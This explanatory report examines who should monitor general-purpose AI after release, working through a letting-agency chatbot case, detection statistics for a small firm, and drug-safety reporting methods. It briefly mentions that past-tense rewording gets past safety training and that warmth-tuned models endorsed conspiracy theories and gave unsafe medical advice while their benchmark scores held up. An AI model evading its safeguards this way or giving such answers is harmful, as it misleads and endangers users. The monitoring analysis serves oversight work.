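# Who should bear the burden of post-deployment monitoring for general-purpose AI

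## What monitoring after release involves and who could do it

Post-deployment monitoring is the collection and analysis of evidence about how a released AI system behaves and what effects it has. This is hard to organise for general-purpose AI because one company releases a model, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, and many others put it to many different uses. The company that trains and releases the model is its developer. EU law uses the word "provider", which also covers whoever markets a system built on the model. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to its own customers, such as a national bank or a letting agency with a chatbot on its website. The agency is a small deployer, meaning that its usage is modest and nobody on its staff has the job of monitoring AI.

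In 2025 the US standards agency NIST held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after release, for about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that somebody needs to do this monitoring. The questions that participants left open included "Who should do monitoring?"

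### Why testing before release misses some harms

Before releasing a model, developers run it on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and have people try to provoke harmful output. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results often fail to predict what a model does in ordinary use.

Tests before release can miss problems, partly because nobody can list all of a general-purpose model's uses in advance. Customers make requests that the test designers didn't think of. Even rewording a request can get past a model's safety training, as researchers showed by putting a harmful request in the past tense. In another experiment, researchers trained language models further to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe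 medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. That experiment was itself a test, so it is stronger evidence against the usual benchmarks than against testing in general. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives more direct evidence from a study of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, where models with strong benchmark results still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

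Tests miss rare failures because they are small. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations will probably not appear in a test of a few thousand. A model can also answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, so one run without a failure is weak evidence that the model will handle that prompt well again.

Some harms take months to develop. A person who talks to a chatbot every evening may come to depend on it, and no test of single answers can show that. Few researchers have followed users over long periods, partly because outsiders have little access to records of real conversations.

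Finally, the system the developer tested may differ from the one in use a year later. The developer may release a new version, the deployer may rewrite its instructions to the model, or customers may start asking about something else. Engineers call a gradual change in a system's inputs or performance "drift", and tests run before release cannot detect it.

### One message through the supply chain

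Suppose the letting agency has 400 tenants and its chatbot runs on a model rented through a cloud company. A tenant writes that the new boiler seems to bring on headaches. The agency has instructed the chatbot to keep its answers short and direct repair questions to the booking form, so the chatbot suggests a painkiller and offers an engineer's visit on Tuesday. The boiler is leaking carbon monoxide, and two days later the tenant is in hospital.

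The tenant knows the question, the answer and the outcome, and can keep a screenshot, but doesn't know what instructions the chatbot was given or which model produced the answer. Hospital staff know the diagnosis but have little reason to ask about a chatbot.

The agency's application puts the agency's standing instructions, or system prompt, before the tenant's message and sends both to the model. The agency can read and store the whole exchange. It knows who the tenant is, and the tenant may phone to complain. It can add a rule about gas appliances the same afternoon or take the chatbot down, but it cannot alter the model. It also may not know every instruction the model received. If it bought the chatbot from a software firm, that firm may have added its own system prompt, and according to *Position is Power* (2025), each organisation in such a chain can see only the prompts it contributed.

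The cloud host is next in the chain and runs the model on its servers. Settings and contracts determine whether the message is stored there. According to AWS's *Data retention*, a customer of Amazon's Bedrock service can choose a mode in which Amazon neither writes requests and responses to durable storage nor shares them with the model's developer. Another mode allows Amazon to keep the data and pass it to the developer, and some models are available only on those terms. The host can run automatic checks for abuse and cut off a customer who breaks its rules.

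What the developer sees varies just as much. When a deployer connects directly to the developer's own service, the developer is also the host. By default, OpenAI keeps logs that may contain prompts and responses for up to 30 days to enforce its usage policies, and longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs the data to prevent harm. Customers can keep their content out of those logs with OpenAI's approval. Anthropic likewise deletes its business customers' API traffic within 30 days, with some exceptions. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* lists these exceptions, which include agreements to retain nothing. For its Mythos-class models, however, Anthropic has required 30 days' retention on every platform that offers them since 9 June 2026, as its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains.

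In the case of the tenant with the boiler, the developer may never have stored the conversation. If it did, it kept the text for a month in a log meant to catch abuse, and a question about a headache does not look like abuse. If someone complains in the third month, the developer will usually have deleted its copy. Yet only the developer can change the model itself, and such a change can affect every application that uses the model.

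Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can run a copy. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop point out in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) that a cloud host often still handles the traffic of such "open-weight" models. But once people run copies on their own hardware, nobody can collect usage data at scale. The developer also loses the power to correct problems, and a participant in the NIST workshops described open-weight models as "impossible to retract".

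Stein and colleagues sort the information needed for monitoring into three kinds: which organisations use a model and how much, how people use a particular application, and what harm or benefit follows. Hosts usually hold the first kind and application makers the second. The third is often held outside the supply chain, as in the hospital case.

### What counts as evidence of harm

The tenant's poisoning is an incident, an event in which an AI system caused harm. If the tenant had ignored the advice and called the gas emergency line, it would have been a near miss, in which the system could have caused harm but did not. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, counts near harms as incidents, while the OECD's definition requires actual harm; the law has narrower categories still. Distinguishing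 near misses from incidents is useful because near misses reveal dangers without anyone being harmed. Older high-risk industries record them systematically, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

One poisoned tenant proves little about the model. If four agencies report similar answers about boilers, those reports are a signal, which is evidence that a product may be causing harm, strong enough to justify investigation but short of proof. To judge how serious the signal is, an investigator also needs to know the exposure, which is the amount of use in which the harm could have occurred. In this case, the exposure is the number of conversations in which somebody described symptoms near a gas appliance, not counting the thousands about rent and parking. Four bad answers in fifty such conversations would be alarming, while four in fifty thousand would be a harm rate a thousand times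 lower but might still call for a correction.

There are two ways to find such cases. Spontaneous reporting, or passive surveillance, relies on people to report suspected harm. Active surveillance searches existing records on a fixed plan, such as a monthly check of every conversation that mentions a boiler. Reports from people are still useful when searches are automated. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of production incidents in generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. Those incidents were failures in running services, which software should detect fairly easily, whereas a harm in a tenant's kitchen leaves much less evidence for a monitor to find.

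### Five tasks and three ways to divide them

Monitoring consists of five tasks: keeping records, recognising harm, reporting it, investigating it and correcting the cause. In the boiler case, the agency could keep the conversation and, after the phone call, recognise and report the harm, but it would struggle to investigate. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) explains that a company at the end of the chain cannot probe a rented model as it could its own, so it has to base its explanation on those of its suppliers, which become less reliable as they pass along the chain. The cause may also be an interaction, as in the boiler case, where a cautious model and a harmless-looking instruction to keep answers short together produced the bad advice. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) lists such interactions among the reasons why an organisation that uses AI may be unaware of a risk it is supposed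 to manage. Suppliers may also keep what they know confidential, or not know that they have created a risk.

Different parties could do this work, pay for it and be liable if nobody does it. For example, a developer could pay for tools that deployers use to keep records, or a public body could investigate with money from industry. Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor unless the incentives are right, so who pays can affect what monitors find.

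Contracts already assign some responsibility, but not always to the party best able to meet it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that customers are responsible for what they and their users put into the service and for the content that comes out. OpenAI makes customers who opt out of its ordinary abuse logs responsible for their users' compliance with its policies. A letting agency, for example, can accept such terms without having anyone who can read logs. Participants in the NIST workshops named the cost of monitoring and the difficulty of hiring qualified people as barriers for organisations in general.

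There are three broad arrangements for the search itself.

| Arrangement | Who searches for harm | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-centred | The developer, in all the traffic it can see | Little knowledge of what happened after the conversation | OpenAI checks API logs for breaches of its usage policies |
| Deployer-centred | Each deployer, in its own application | Too few cases, and often no specialist staff | A hospital checks whether an AI tool is safe in its own clinical work |
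| Pooled | A shared body, with reports, records or query results from many organisations | Dependence on what members send and on records that match | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gathers reports of suspected drug reactions in one database |

Monitoring duties are often divided between parties. In health care, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) makes developers responsible for tracking drift and system stability, and the organisations that adopt a product responsible for checking its safety in use. That division is sensible, but a hospital working alone that finds a problem still cannot tell whether other hospitals have it too.

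The case for pooling information from monitoring is that a very large number of applications rely on a small number of models. A fault in one model can cause trouble in a bank, a school and a letting agency in the same week, and each may mistake it for a local problem. *Post-Deployment Regulatory Oversight for General-Purpose Large Language Models*, an abstract from 2023, argues on these grounds for public oversight across sectors, possibly by a new agency. Pooling is difficult in practice because conversations contain personal data that a company may not lawfully share without consent, and because developers and hosts have promised business customers confidentiality. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists the lack of infrastructure for sharing findings among the main difficulties in tracking how people use AI.

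### Why drug safety is a useful comparison

Medicine has dealt with a similar problem for decades. One company makes a drug, thousands of doctors prescribe it, and some of its harms are too rare for any one doctor to recognise. A doctor whose patient develops liver trouble may blame alcohol or bad luck. If there are fifty such patients in different towns, only someone who has all their reports can see the pattern.

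Drug makers, like AI developers, test their products before release and miss some problems. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) notes that studies before approval generally have no more than 3,000 participants and tend to leave out patients who are very young, very old or ill with something else. A trial of that size will probably miss a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000. Regulators therefore accept reports after approval from patients, carers, health workers and manufacturers, and treat each one as a suspicion to check. One method is to stop the drug, see whether the symptom goes away, and in some cases give the drug again. For AI, Balendran and colleagues propose trying to reproduce the error under the same conditions and removing parts of the system one at a time to find which one caused it.

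The comparison with drugs is limited because a drug stays the same, while a developer updates its model and deployers put it to many uses. A software correction can reach users far faster than a new formula can replace tablets they already have, but the changes and the variety of uses make reports harder to combine. Ten reports about one model may concern three versions, each under different instructions and in a different line of business, and by the time anyone investigates, the developer may have withdrawn the version that caused the harm. A useful report would have to give the version, the other software involved and the sequence of events that led to the error, all of which Balendran and colleagues include in their proposed template. Of these, the tenant with the boiler could supply only part of the sequence of events.

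## What a small firm can detect in its own chatbot

A small deployer can read any of its chatbot's conversations, but it may have too few for a rare harm to appear. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a twelve-person firm sells electric bicycles and spare batteries online. Its support chatbot runs on a model rented from a developer and handles 3,000 conversations a month, mostly about deliveries and returns. Occasionally a customer reports a swollen battery. Swollen lithium batteries can catch fire, so the chatbot should tell the customer to stop charging. In 1 conversation in 10,000, it instead tells a customer with a swollen battery to keep charging.

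For simplicity, each such answer counts here as one harm, though most would be near misses because most of the batteries would not burn. Fires would be rarer than such answers, so the firm would wait longer to see one.

### How long a rare harm takes to appear

Let p be the chance that any one conversation goes wrong in this way. The chance that it goes well is 1 − p. If the conversations are independent of one another, the chance that n of them all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one bad conversation, the firm needs enough conversations to bring that figure down to 5%:

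(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n is about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

For the swollen-battery fault, 3/p is 30,000 conversations, or ten months of the firm's traffic. The average wait for a first case is a little over three months, but one firm in twenty would still have had no case after ten months. For a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, 3/p is 300,000 conversations, or more than eight years of traffic.

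The same rule lets a firm that has found no bad conversations set an upper limit on their rate. After n conversations without a bad one, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n, as long as n is more than about 30. If it has 36,000 conversations in a year and none are bad, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 12,000. That figure is an upper limit and shouldn't be read as an estimate. Drug-safety staff use the same rule for side effects that never occurred in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make some of these side effects look more common than they are. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a tester needs 299 trials without harm to rule out a 1% harm rate with the same confidence.

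The firm's position is worse than the formula suggests, for two reasons. First, bad conversations may not be independent. If a batch of batteries swells in a hot July, several cases will arrive together, followed by a long stretch with none. Second, the model changes. If the developer replaces it every six months, the firm never collects more than 18,000 conversations with one version. Even if none of those conversations goes wrong, the firm cannot rule out a fault as common as 1 in 6,000, and it has to start counting again with the next version.

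### Noticing that a harm has become more common

Suppose the firm knows that the swollen-battery fault occurs once in 10,000 conversations, and it wants to find out whether an update has doubled the rate. In 100,000 conversations, it would expect ten faults at the old rate and twenty at the doubled rate. Actual counts vary by chance. They follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events, and a count of 13 would be unremarkable at the old rate. So the firm has to choose a count high enough to treat as an alarm.

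If the firm chooses 16 as its threshold, an unchanged chatbot will reach it by chance about 5% of the time (the false-alarm rate). A chatbot whose fault has become twice as common will reach it about 84% of the time (the power of the test). Researchers commonly ask for 80% power, which would require at least about 91,000 conversations. The firm needs nearly three years to collect 100,000.

Even that requires the firm to know the old rate already. If it has to measure the rate itself, it needs roughly 180,000 conversations before the update and as many after it, which would take ten years.

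Large changes are much easier to catch. If an update makes the fault ten times as common, the firm can expect three bad conversations a month instead of 0.3. An alarm that goes off at two or more in a month has about an 80% chance of catching the increase in any given month. When nothing has changed, it goes off in fewer than 4% of months. Over a year of monthly checks, though, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 36%.

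The firm also has to account for changes in its sales. If it sells twice as many bicycles in spring, bad conversations will double even if the chatbot hasn't changed. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count of incidents combines the rate of harm, the amount of use and people's readiness to report. The firm can correct for the amount of use by dividing the count by a measure of exposure, preferably the number of conversations about batteries.

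### Recognising the harm in the transcripts

The waiting times given so far assume that someone recognises every bad conversation as soon as it happens. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing evidence of harm from medical treatments, advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for adverse events when a trial reports none. The same question applies when a firm reports a year without bad conversations.

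Staff who read a random 2% of transcripts would read 60 a month and need almost 42 years to have a 95% chance of seeing the swollen-battery fault. If they find no faults in a month, they can rule out only a fault that affects more than about 1 conversation in 20. After a year without finding any, they can rule out one that affects more than about 1 in 240. Reading at random is still worth doing, because a chatbot that misquotes delivery prices will probably do so often.

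Staff can do better by choosing what to read. If 60 of the month's conversations mention a battery problem, searching for "battery" and reading the results would find nearly all of them for the same effort. The search would miss some, such as one where a customer writes that "the thing under the frame has gone fat". The larger drawback is that the firm has to think of a danger before it can search for it.

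An automated checker, usually another language model instructed to look for dangerous advice, can review all 3,000 conversations each month. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If the fault appears in 1 in 10,000 conversations, the checker would raise about 30 false alarms and 0.27 true ones a month. Over a year, staff would open about 360 harmless transcripts and find about three harmful ones. A flagged transcript would still be about 90 times as likely to contain the fault as one picked at random. If the fault appears in 1 in 100,000 conversations, there would be about 1,100 false alarms for each true one, and few people would stay careful through that many transcripts.

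The firm could make the checker less sensitive to cut the number of false alarms, but it would then miss more real cases. Sidhu and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how many errors of each kind are tolerable, writing the limits down and adjusting the checker after every model update. A stricter checker will find a higher rate of harm even if the chatbot hasn't changed, so the firm can't compare counts from before and after an adjustment.

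A sensitivity of 90% is also optimistic for a danger that nobody described to the checker. If the checker runs on the same model as the chatbot, it may accept the same bad advice. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), which uses a language model as a judge, lists the judge's fallibility among the limits of its method. And no checker can find a harm that leaves no trace in the conversation. If a customer thanks the chatbot and goes back to charging the battery, the transcript looks like a success.

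### Adding 199 other firms

Suppose 200 such firms use the same model, each with 3,000 conversations a month, and send what they find to one place. Together they have 600,000 conversations a month. The table gives the time needed for a 95% chance of at least one case.

| Rate of the harm | Cases a month in one firm | Wait in one firm | Wait across 200 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 1 month | under 4 hours |
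| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3 | 10 months | 1.5 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.03 | over 8 years | 15 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 83 years | 5 months |

A harm that occurs at a rate of 1 in 100,000, which one firm might not see in eight years, should therefore appear somewhere in the pool within about two weeks, and six cases would typically appear each month. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take the pool about 50 days. Harms this rare matter in practice. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports that harmful outputs from a supposedly safe model are in many cases rare but would still occur at the scale of ordinary deployment.

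If all 200 firms run the checker described above and pool their results, they will get about 6,000 false alarms a month and five or six true ones. Pooling helps because it puts the true cases side by side, and five or six similar ones in a month are a signal. It doesn't reduce the reading. At three minutes per alarm, the work takes 300 hours, or an hour and a half per firm, which is what each would spend alone.

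The advantage remains even when reporting is quite poor. If staff recognise and report only a tenth of cases, the wait for a harm of 1 in 100,000 rises from 15 days to five months, while a single firm with the same reporting rate would wait 83 years. Investigators can also allow for missing reports when they judge how surprising a count is. For drugs, *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* recommends calculating how likely the observed number of cases would be by chance, then repeating the calculation with that number multiplied by up to ten.

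All of this assumes that the firms' chatbots have the same fault. If the firms are spread evenly across three versions of the model and only one version is faulty, the wait triples to 45 days.

### A fault that only one firm has

The bicycle firm brought out a new battery last year, but its chatbot still draws on an old manual. In 1 conversation in 1,000, it tells an owner of the new battery to use the old charger, which can overheat the battery. The firm can expect three such conversations a month, with a 95% chance of at least one in the first month. Its staff know which charger fits, so they will recognise the mistake as soon as they read the conversation or a customer phones about it.

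In the pool, those three conversations are 3 among 600,000. Whether anyone notices them depends on how analysts keep the records. Suppose they count only totals and file the cases under "wrong product advice", which occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations at every firm. They would expect about 60 reports a month, but the count would often fall anywhere from 45 to 75, so three more would make no visible difference.

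Analysts could instead keep the firm's name on each report and look at each firm separately. With 200 comparisons a month, some firms would stand out by chance. If three reports from one firm triggered an alarm, analysts could expect a false alarm in most months. A threshold of four would cut this to about one false alarm every year and a half, but it would catch the charger fault in only about a third of months. The bicycle firm's own staff need no threshold, because one customer with the wrong charger is enough to make them check the manual.

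A small firm on its own is well placed to find faults that come from its own documents, instructions and products, especially common ones, but it would struggle to find a rare fault in the model, even with careful staff.

### What the firm can do in a day a month

The firm can still do several useful tasks. The hours below are rough estimates for this one firm, based on three minutes to read a transcript, one model update every two months and two cases a year worth passing on.

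| Task | What it involves | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| Record the model version | Note the version, system prompt and settings whenever one changes | 0.25 |
| Keep logs | Store conversations with their date and model version; delete them on schedule | 0.5 |
| Run a complaint channel | Offer a "report a problem" link and note complaints made by phone | 1.5 |
| Read a sample | Read 60 transcripts, some at random and some on known dangers | 3 |
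| Check alarms | Read the 30 or so conversations that the checker flags | 1.5 |
| Test after each update | Put 30 questions to the chatbot, three times each | 1 |
| Pass on striking cases | Write up the case and send it to the supplier | 0.25 |

The total is eight hours, or one person's working day. Setting up the logs, the complaint link and the checker might take another two or three days.

Few small firms seem to do this much. In Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey*, 351 people answered questions about their organisations. The published results give conflicting figures for the share of small companies that monitor their AI systems in production, 9% in the summary and 29% in a later passage. Both are well below the 48% for organisations of all sizes. Only 36% of the small companies had a plan for responding to AI incidents. "Small" here means up to 500 employees, so the figures may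 be too high for a firm of twelve. The organisers also recruited people partly through AI newsletters, whose readers are probably more interested in the subject than most people.

Other surveys have similar findings. *AI adoption insights* (Leaver, 2026) reports that about half of the small and medium-sized Australian businesses that use AI check its output before it affects customers, but that formal ways for customers to raise concerns are much less common. Checking first is sensible for a newsletter or a quotation, but it doesn't work for a live chatbot, which answers before anyone can look. The complaint channel therefore matters more for the bicycle firm than for a business that uses AI only to draft text. MYOB, an accounting software company, found that 85% of small and medium-sized businesses had no formal AI policy, according to *Getting the foundations right for responsible AI in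 small businesses* (Vido, 2026). The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* found that most businesses with concerns about AI, such as its accuracy, had not let those concerns prevent or delay their use of it.

Records come first because every other task depends on them. The firm can't count on the developer or host to have a copy of an old conversation, so it needs its own. Sidhu and colleagues advise logging inputs, outputs, the model version and the settings, with a dated record of every change, while collecting as little personal data as possible. For the bicycle firm, that could mean removing names and addresses from stored transcripts and keeping the rest for a year. The firm should also write down who can switch the chatbot off and how, which twelve people can settle in ten minutes. In ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape* (2026), 56% of respondents,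 not all of them from small firms, did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident.

Of these tasks, only the complaint channel can show the firm what happened after a conversation. The firm can't use it to measure the rate of harm, though. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe expected only unhappy people to respond to automatic requests for feedback. This bias matters little for finding dangerous answers, since the firm most needs to hear from unhappy customers. But a customer who believes the chatbot's bad advice has no reason to complain until something goes wrong.

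The firm can buy some of the monitoring tools it needs. According to Sidhu and colleagues, Microsoft has offered Azure cloud customers a service that continuously monitors their AI applications since May 2025, as well as a tool that simulates attacks on them. Amazon has filters that block or alter harmful output. Rao and colleagues describe a fast-growing market in monitoring tools, some of them free and open-source, but workshop participants did not know whether anyone had independently assessed them. A bought tool also needs correct answers to compare with the chatbot's replies. The firm can supply these for its own chargers and delivery terms, but perhaps not for battery chemistry.

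Testing after an update lets the firm look for known dangers before customers run into them. Staff could write 30 questions they know the answers to, including several about swollen batteries and chargers, and put each to the chatbot three times. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each prompt 20 times through Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. A single run matched the majority verdict of the 20 for 92.5% of prompts, and three runs did so for about 95%.

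Three good answers do not show that the chatbot is reliable, however. A chatbot that gets a question wrong 63% of the time will still answer correctly three times in a row about once in twenty tests. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) tested each prompt three times on each of four models and found no failures in 81.7% of the combinations of prompt and model. A few prompts accounted for most of the failures. The firm should therefore repeat its most dangerous questions many more times. If a script asks about a swollen battery 300 times and every answer is sound, the failure rate for that question is probably below 1%, though a customer who words it differently may still get a bad answer.

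One well-chosen test can provide as much evidence as thousands of ordinary conversations. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a test elicits harm from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from a safe one 10% of the time. Passing this test once is as much evidence of safety as passing about 4,400 prompts from a general benchmark on which the unsafe model fails once in 1,000 prompts and the safe one once in 2,000. A test built from a real complaint may be nearly as informative, because the firm already knows a wording that caused trouble.

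Passing on a striking case takes the least time and may do the most good outside the firm. Suppose the firm is unsure whether the swollen-battery fault occurs once in 10,000 conversations or half as often. By Kaur's method, a month without a case lowers the odds of the higher rate by about 14%, while a month with one case raises them by about 72%. For harms rarer than about 1 in 4,300, the firm learns more from a month with one case than from a clean month. Anyone who can reproduce the bad answer has also proved that the model is capable of it, which no number of good conversations could disprove. The developer can run the same exchange thousands of times and look for similar ones in whatever traffic it has kept.

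The firm may still have trouble finding out where to send the case. Sidhu and colleagues compared the public safety frameworks of eleven AI developers and found that six clearly described a channel for reporting problems, though the others may have channels their frameworks don't mention. Participants in workshops run by Rao and colleagues' agency were unsure where to report bad model behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. The firm should probably send the case to both its software supplier and the developer, with the transcript, the model version, the system prompt and a note of what happened to the battery. It doesn't need to know the cause. The reporting template Sidhu and colleagues propose lists "unknown" among the possible causes, and also accepts it for dates and the number of people affected.

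## How drug regulators find harms in reports, and how many cases they miss

Unlike the bicycle firm, a doctor who suspects that a product has harmed someone has an obvious place to report it. Many countries collect such reports in national databases, and the US database for drugs has entries going back to 1969, according to FDA slides. Most of these cases are there because a patient or doctor chose to mention them, so the databases are a good test of what pooled voluntary reports can reveal and how much they leave out.

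### From the patient to the database

Suppose a woman in Ohio starts taking a new arthritis drug, and three weeks later her skin and eyes turn yellow. Her doctor sends her to the hospital, where tests show liver damage. The cause might be the drug, another medicine she takes, or a virus.

Neither the woman nor her doctor has to report this. The FDA relies on voluntary reports, according to its *Reporting By Health Professionals*, and offers one form for professionals and another for patients. The woman and her doctor can also tell the manufacturer, and they don't need to be sure of the cause. The European Medicines Agency's *Reporting suspected side effects* (2026) asks people to report a suspected side effect even if it is unclear whether the medicine caused it, and even if the leaflet in the packet already lists it.

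Once the manufacturer hears about the case, it must prepare a report if there is an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected product and an adverse reaction, according to two FDA officials in *"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance* (Ball and Dal Pan, 2022). Federal regulations set the deadlines (eCFR, *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*). The woman's liver damage is "serious" because it put her in hospital, and "unexpected" if the drug's label doesn't mention it. If it is both, the manufacturer must report it within 15 calendar days and investigate promptly. If the manufacturer cannot get the missing details, it must keep a record of its attempts. It must report milder or already known reactions every quarter for three years after the drug's approval and once a year after that. It must keep its records for ten years, and the FDA can withdraw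 the drug's approval if it fails to keep records or report.

A distributor whose name is on the label has the same 15-day duty for serious, unexpected reactions. It can meet that duty by sending all its reports of serious reactions within five days to the manufacturer, which then handles the remaining steps. A similar rule would suit the bicycle firm, which can recognise a dangerous answer about a battery but cannot investigate a rented model. Under the regulations, a report is also not an admission that the drug caused the harm, and companies are to replace patients' names with codes. An AI company worried about lawsuits or privacy might want similar assurances.

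Ball and Dal Pan wrote in 2022 that the FDA received nearly two million drug reports a year from industry and several hundred thousand directly from the public. Most reports therefore reach the FDA because companies are legally required to submit them. But apart from cases they find in studies or journals, companies can only pass on what a patient or doctor has volunteered.

The reports arrive in an international format that lets software combine them. According to the FDA, each harm gets a term from a standard dictionary, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), so analysts can count "yellow skin" and "jaundice" together. The manufacturer's report also has fields for the product code, lot number, dose, dates and other medicines, and for whether the symptoms went away when the patient stopped taking the drug.

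### The FDA's new database

The FDA used to keep its adverse event reports in seven databases. On 11 March 2026 it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) to replace them. The FDA said the old databases handled about 6 million reports a year on all the products it regulates and cost about $37 million a year to run, which is roughly $6 a report. That doesn't include what manufacturers spend on preparing reports. The agency expects the new system to save about $120 million over five years.

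AEMS opened with reports on drugs, vaccines, cosmetics and animal food. The FDA planned to add reports on the other products it regulates, including medical devices, by the end of May 2026, although its *MDR Data Files* still describes the transfer of device reports as planned for 2026. Anyone can search the dashboard, where new reports appear in near real time instead of once a quarter.

The launch made reports easier to find but not more complete. Companies' reporting duties stayed the same, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026). According to Lakhan's *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)* (2026), the system held 32.8 million reports on drugs and related products on launch day. Of these, 8.8% involved a death and another 54.6% were serious. The patient's age was missing from 38.5% and sex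 from 12.4%. Consumers had sent 48%. The dashboard lists 48.8% as coming from health professionals, but that category includes manufacturers' reports, so it doesn't show how many came directly from clinicians.

The FDA warns users that nobody has verified the information in these reports and that many are duplicates. Faster publication could make these problems worse. CIDRAP, a public health news service, wrote in *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* that it was unclear how the agency would check claims in real time. Morgan Lewis expects consumers, campaigners and plaintiffs' lawyers to analyze the data themselves, and some to misread it.

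### Comparing reports with what one would expect

With about two million drug reports a year, analysts need a way to decide which ones to look at together. They usually look for disproportionality, meaning that one reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. In this invented example, the database holds 1,000 reports about the arthritis drug and 200,000 about all other drugs.

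| | Liver injury | Every other reaction | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthritis drug | a = 20 | b = 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 199,000 | 200,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the share of the drug's reports that concern liver injury, divided by the same share for all other drugs:

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] = (20/1,000) / (1,000/200,000) = 2% / 0.5% = 4

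If the arthritis drug were like other drugs, about 5 of its 1,000 reports would concern liver injury. Instead, 20 do, four times as many.

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) developed this measure in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, using the UK's database of suspected drug reactions. They treated a drug and a reaction as a signal if there were at least three cases, the PRR was at least 2 and chi-squared was at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what one would expect if the drug and the reaction were unrelated. A value of 4 or more would occur by chance slightly less than once in 20 times. The arthritis drug passes easily, with a chi-squared of about 44.

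The three thresholds are conventions, and other analysts use different ones. One study in the EMA catalogue also used the three-report threshold, but replaced the other two with a requirement that the 95% confidence interval for the PRR be entirely above 1. The arthritis drug's interval is about 2.6 to 6.2, so the drug passes this test too. The EMA has built the PRR into the analysis system for EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected reactions.

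Evans and colleagues tried their thresholds on 15 newly marketed drugs with the highest levels of reporting in the UK and got 481 signals for 1996 to 1998. On further evaluation, 70% were reactions doctors already knew about and 13% were probably effects of the disease the drug was treating. The remaining 17%, about 82 signals, needed more investigation. That is five or six per drug over three years, which a specialist team could manage. The known reactions are some evidence that the method works, since it detected real side effects without using a list of them.

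The PRR depends on what else people report about the drug, so a PRR of 4 does not mean that the drug makes liver injury four times as likely. If the arthritis drug also caused nausea and people filed 4,000 reports of it, the 20 liver cases would be 0.4% of the drug's reports instead of 2%. The PRR would fall to 0.8 and the signal would disappear, although the drug would be just as likely to injure the liver.

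The ratio of observed to expected reports can also mislead when there are few reports. Suppose a rarely used drug has one report of liver injury where the analyst would expect 0.01. Its ratio is 100, which looks far worse than the arthritis drug's 4, but it rests on one patient. Bayesian shrinkage deals with this by assuming at the start that a drug and a reaction are probably unrelated, as most pairs in the database are. This pulls the ratio towards 1, strongly when there are few reports and hardly at all when there are many. One simple version adds half a report to both the observed and the expected number. The single case then gives 1.5/0.51, or about 3, while the arthritis drug's 20 cases give 20.5/5.5, or about 3.7, and now rank higher. The drawback is that a new harm needs a few more reports before it stands out.

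*Signal Detection from Spontaneous Reports* reviews the methods that the UK regulator, the FDA and the World Health Organization's monitoring centre in Uppsala had developed by 2001. All three compare the number of reports received with the number expected. The FDA and Uppsala methods also apply shrinkage, which makes estimates based on few reports less extreme.

Specialists then have to read the cases and check whether the timing fits, what else the patient was taking and whether the illness could explain the reaction. Ball and Dal Pan say this assessment still depends mainly on expert judgement. In 2022 they found no algorithm good enough to work without human review. The best one for identifying possible cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, scored 0.76 against human experts on a scale where 1 is perfect. Language models have improved so much since then that sorting free-text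 reports is probably far cheaper now, but deciding what caused a harm is harder.

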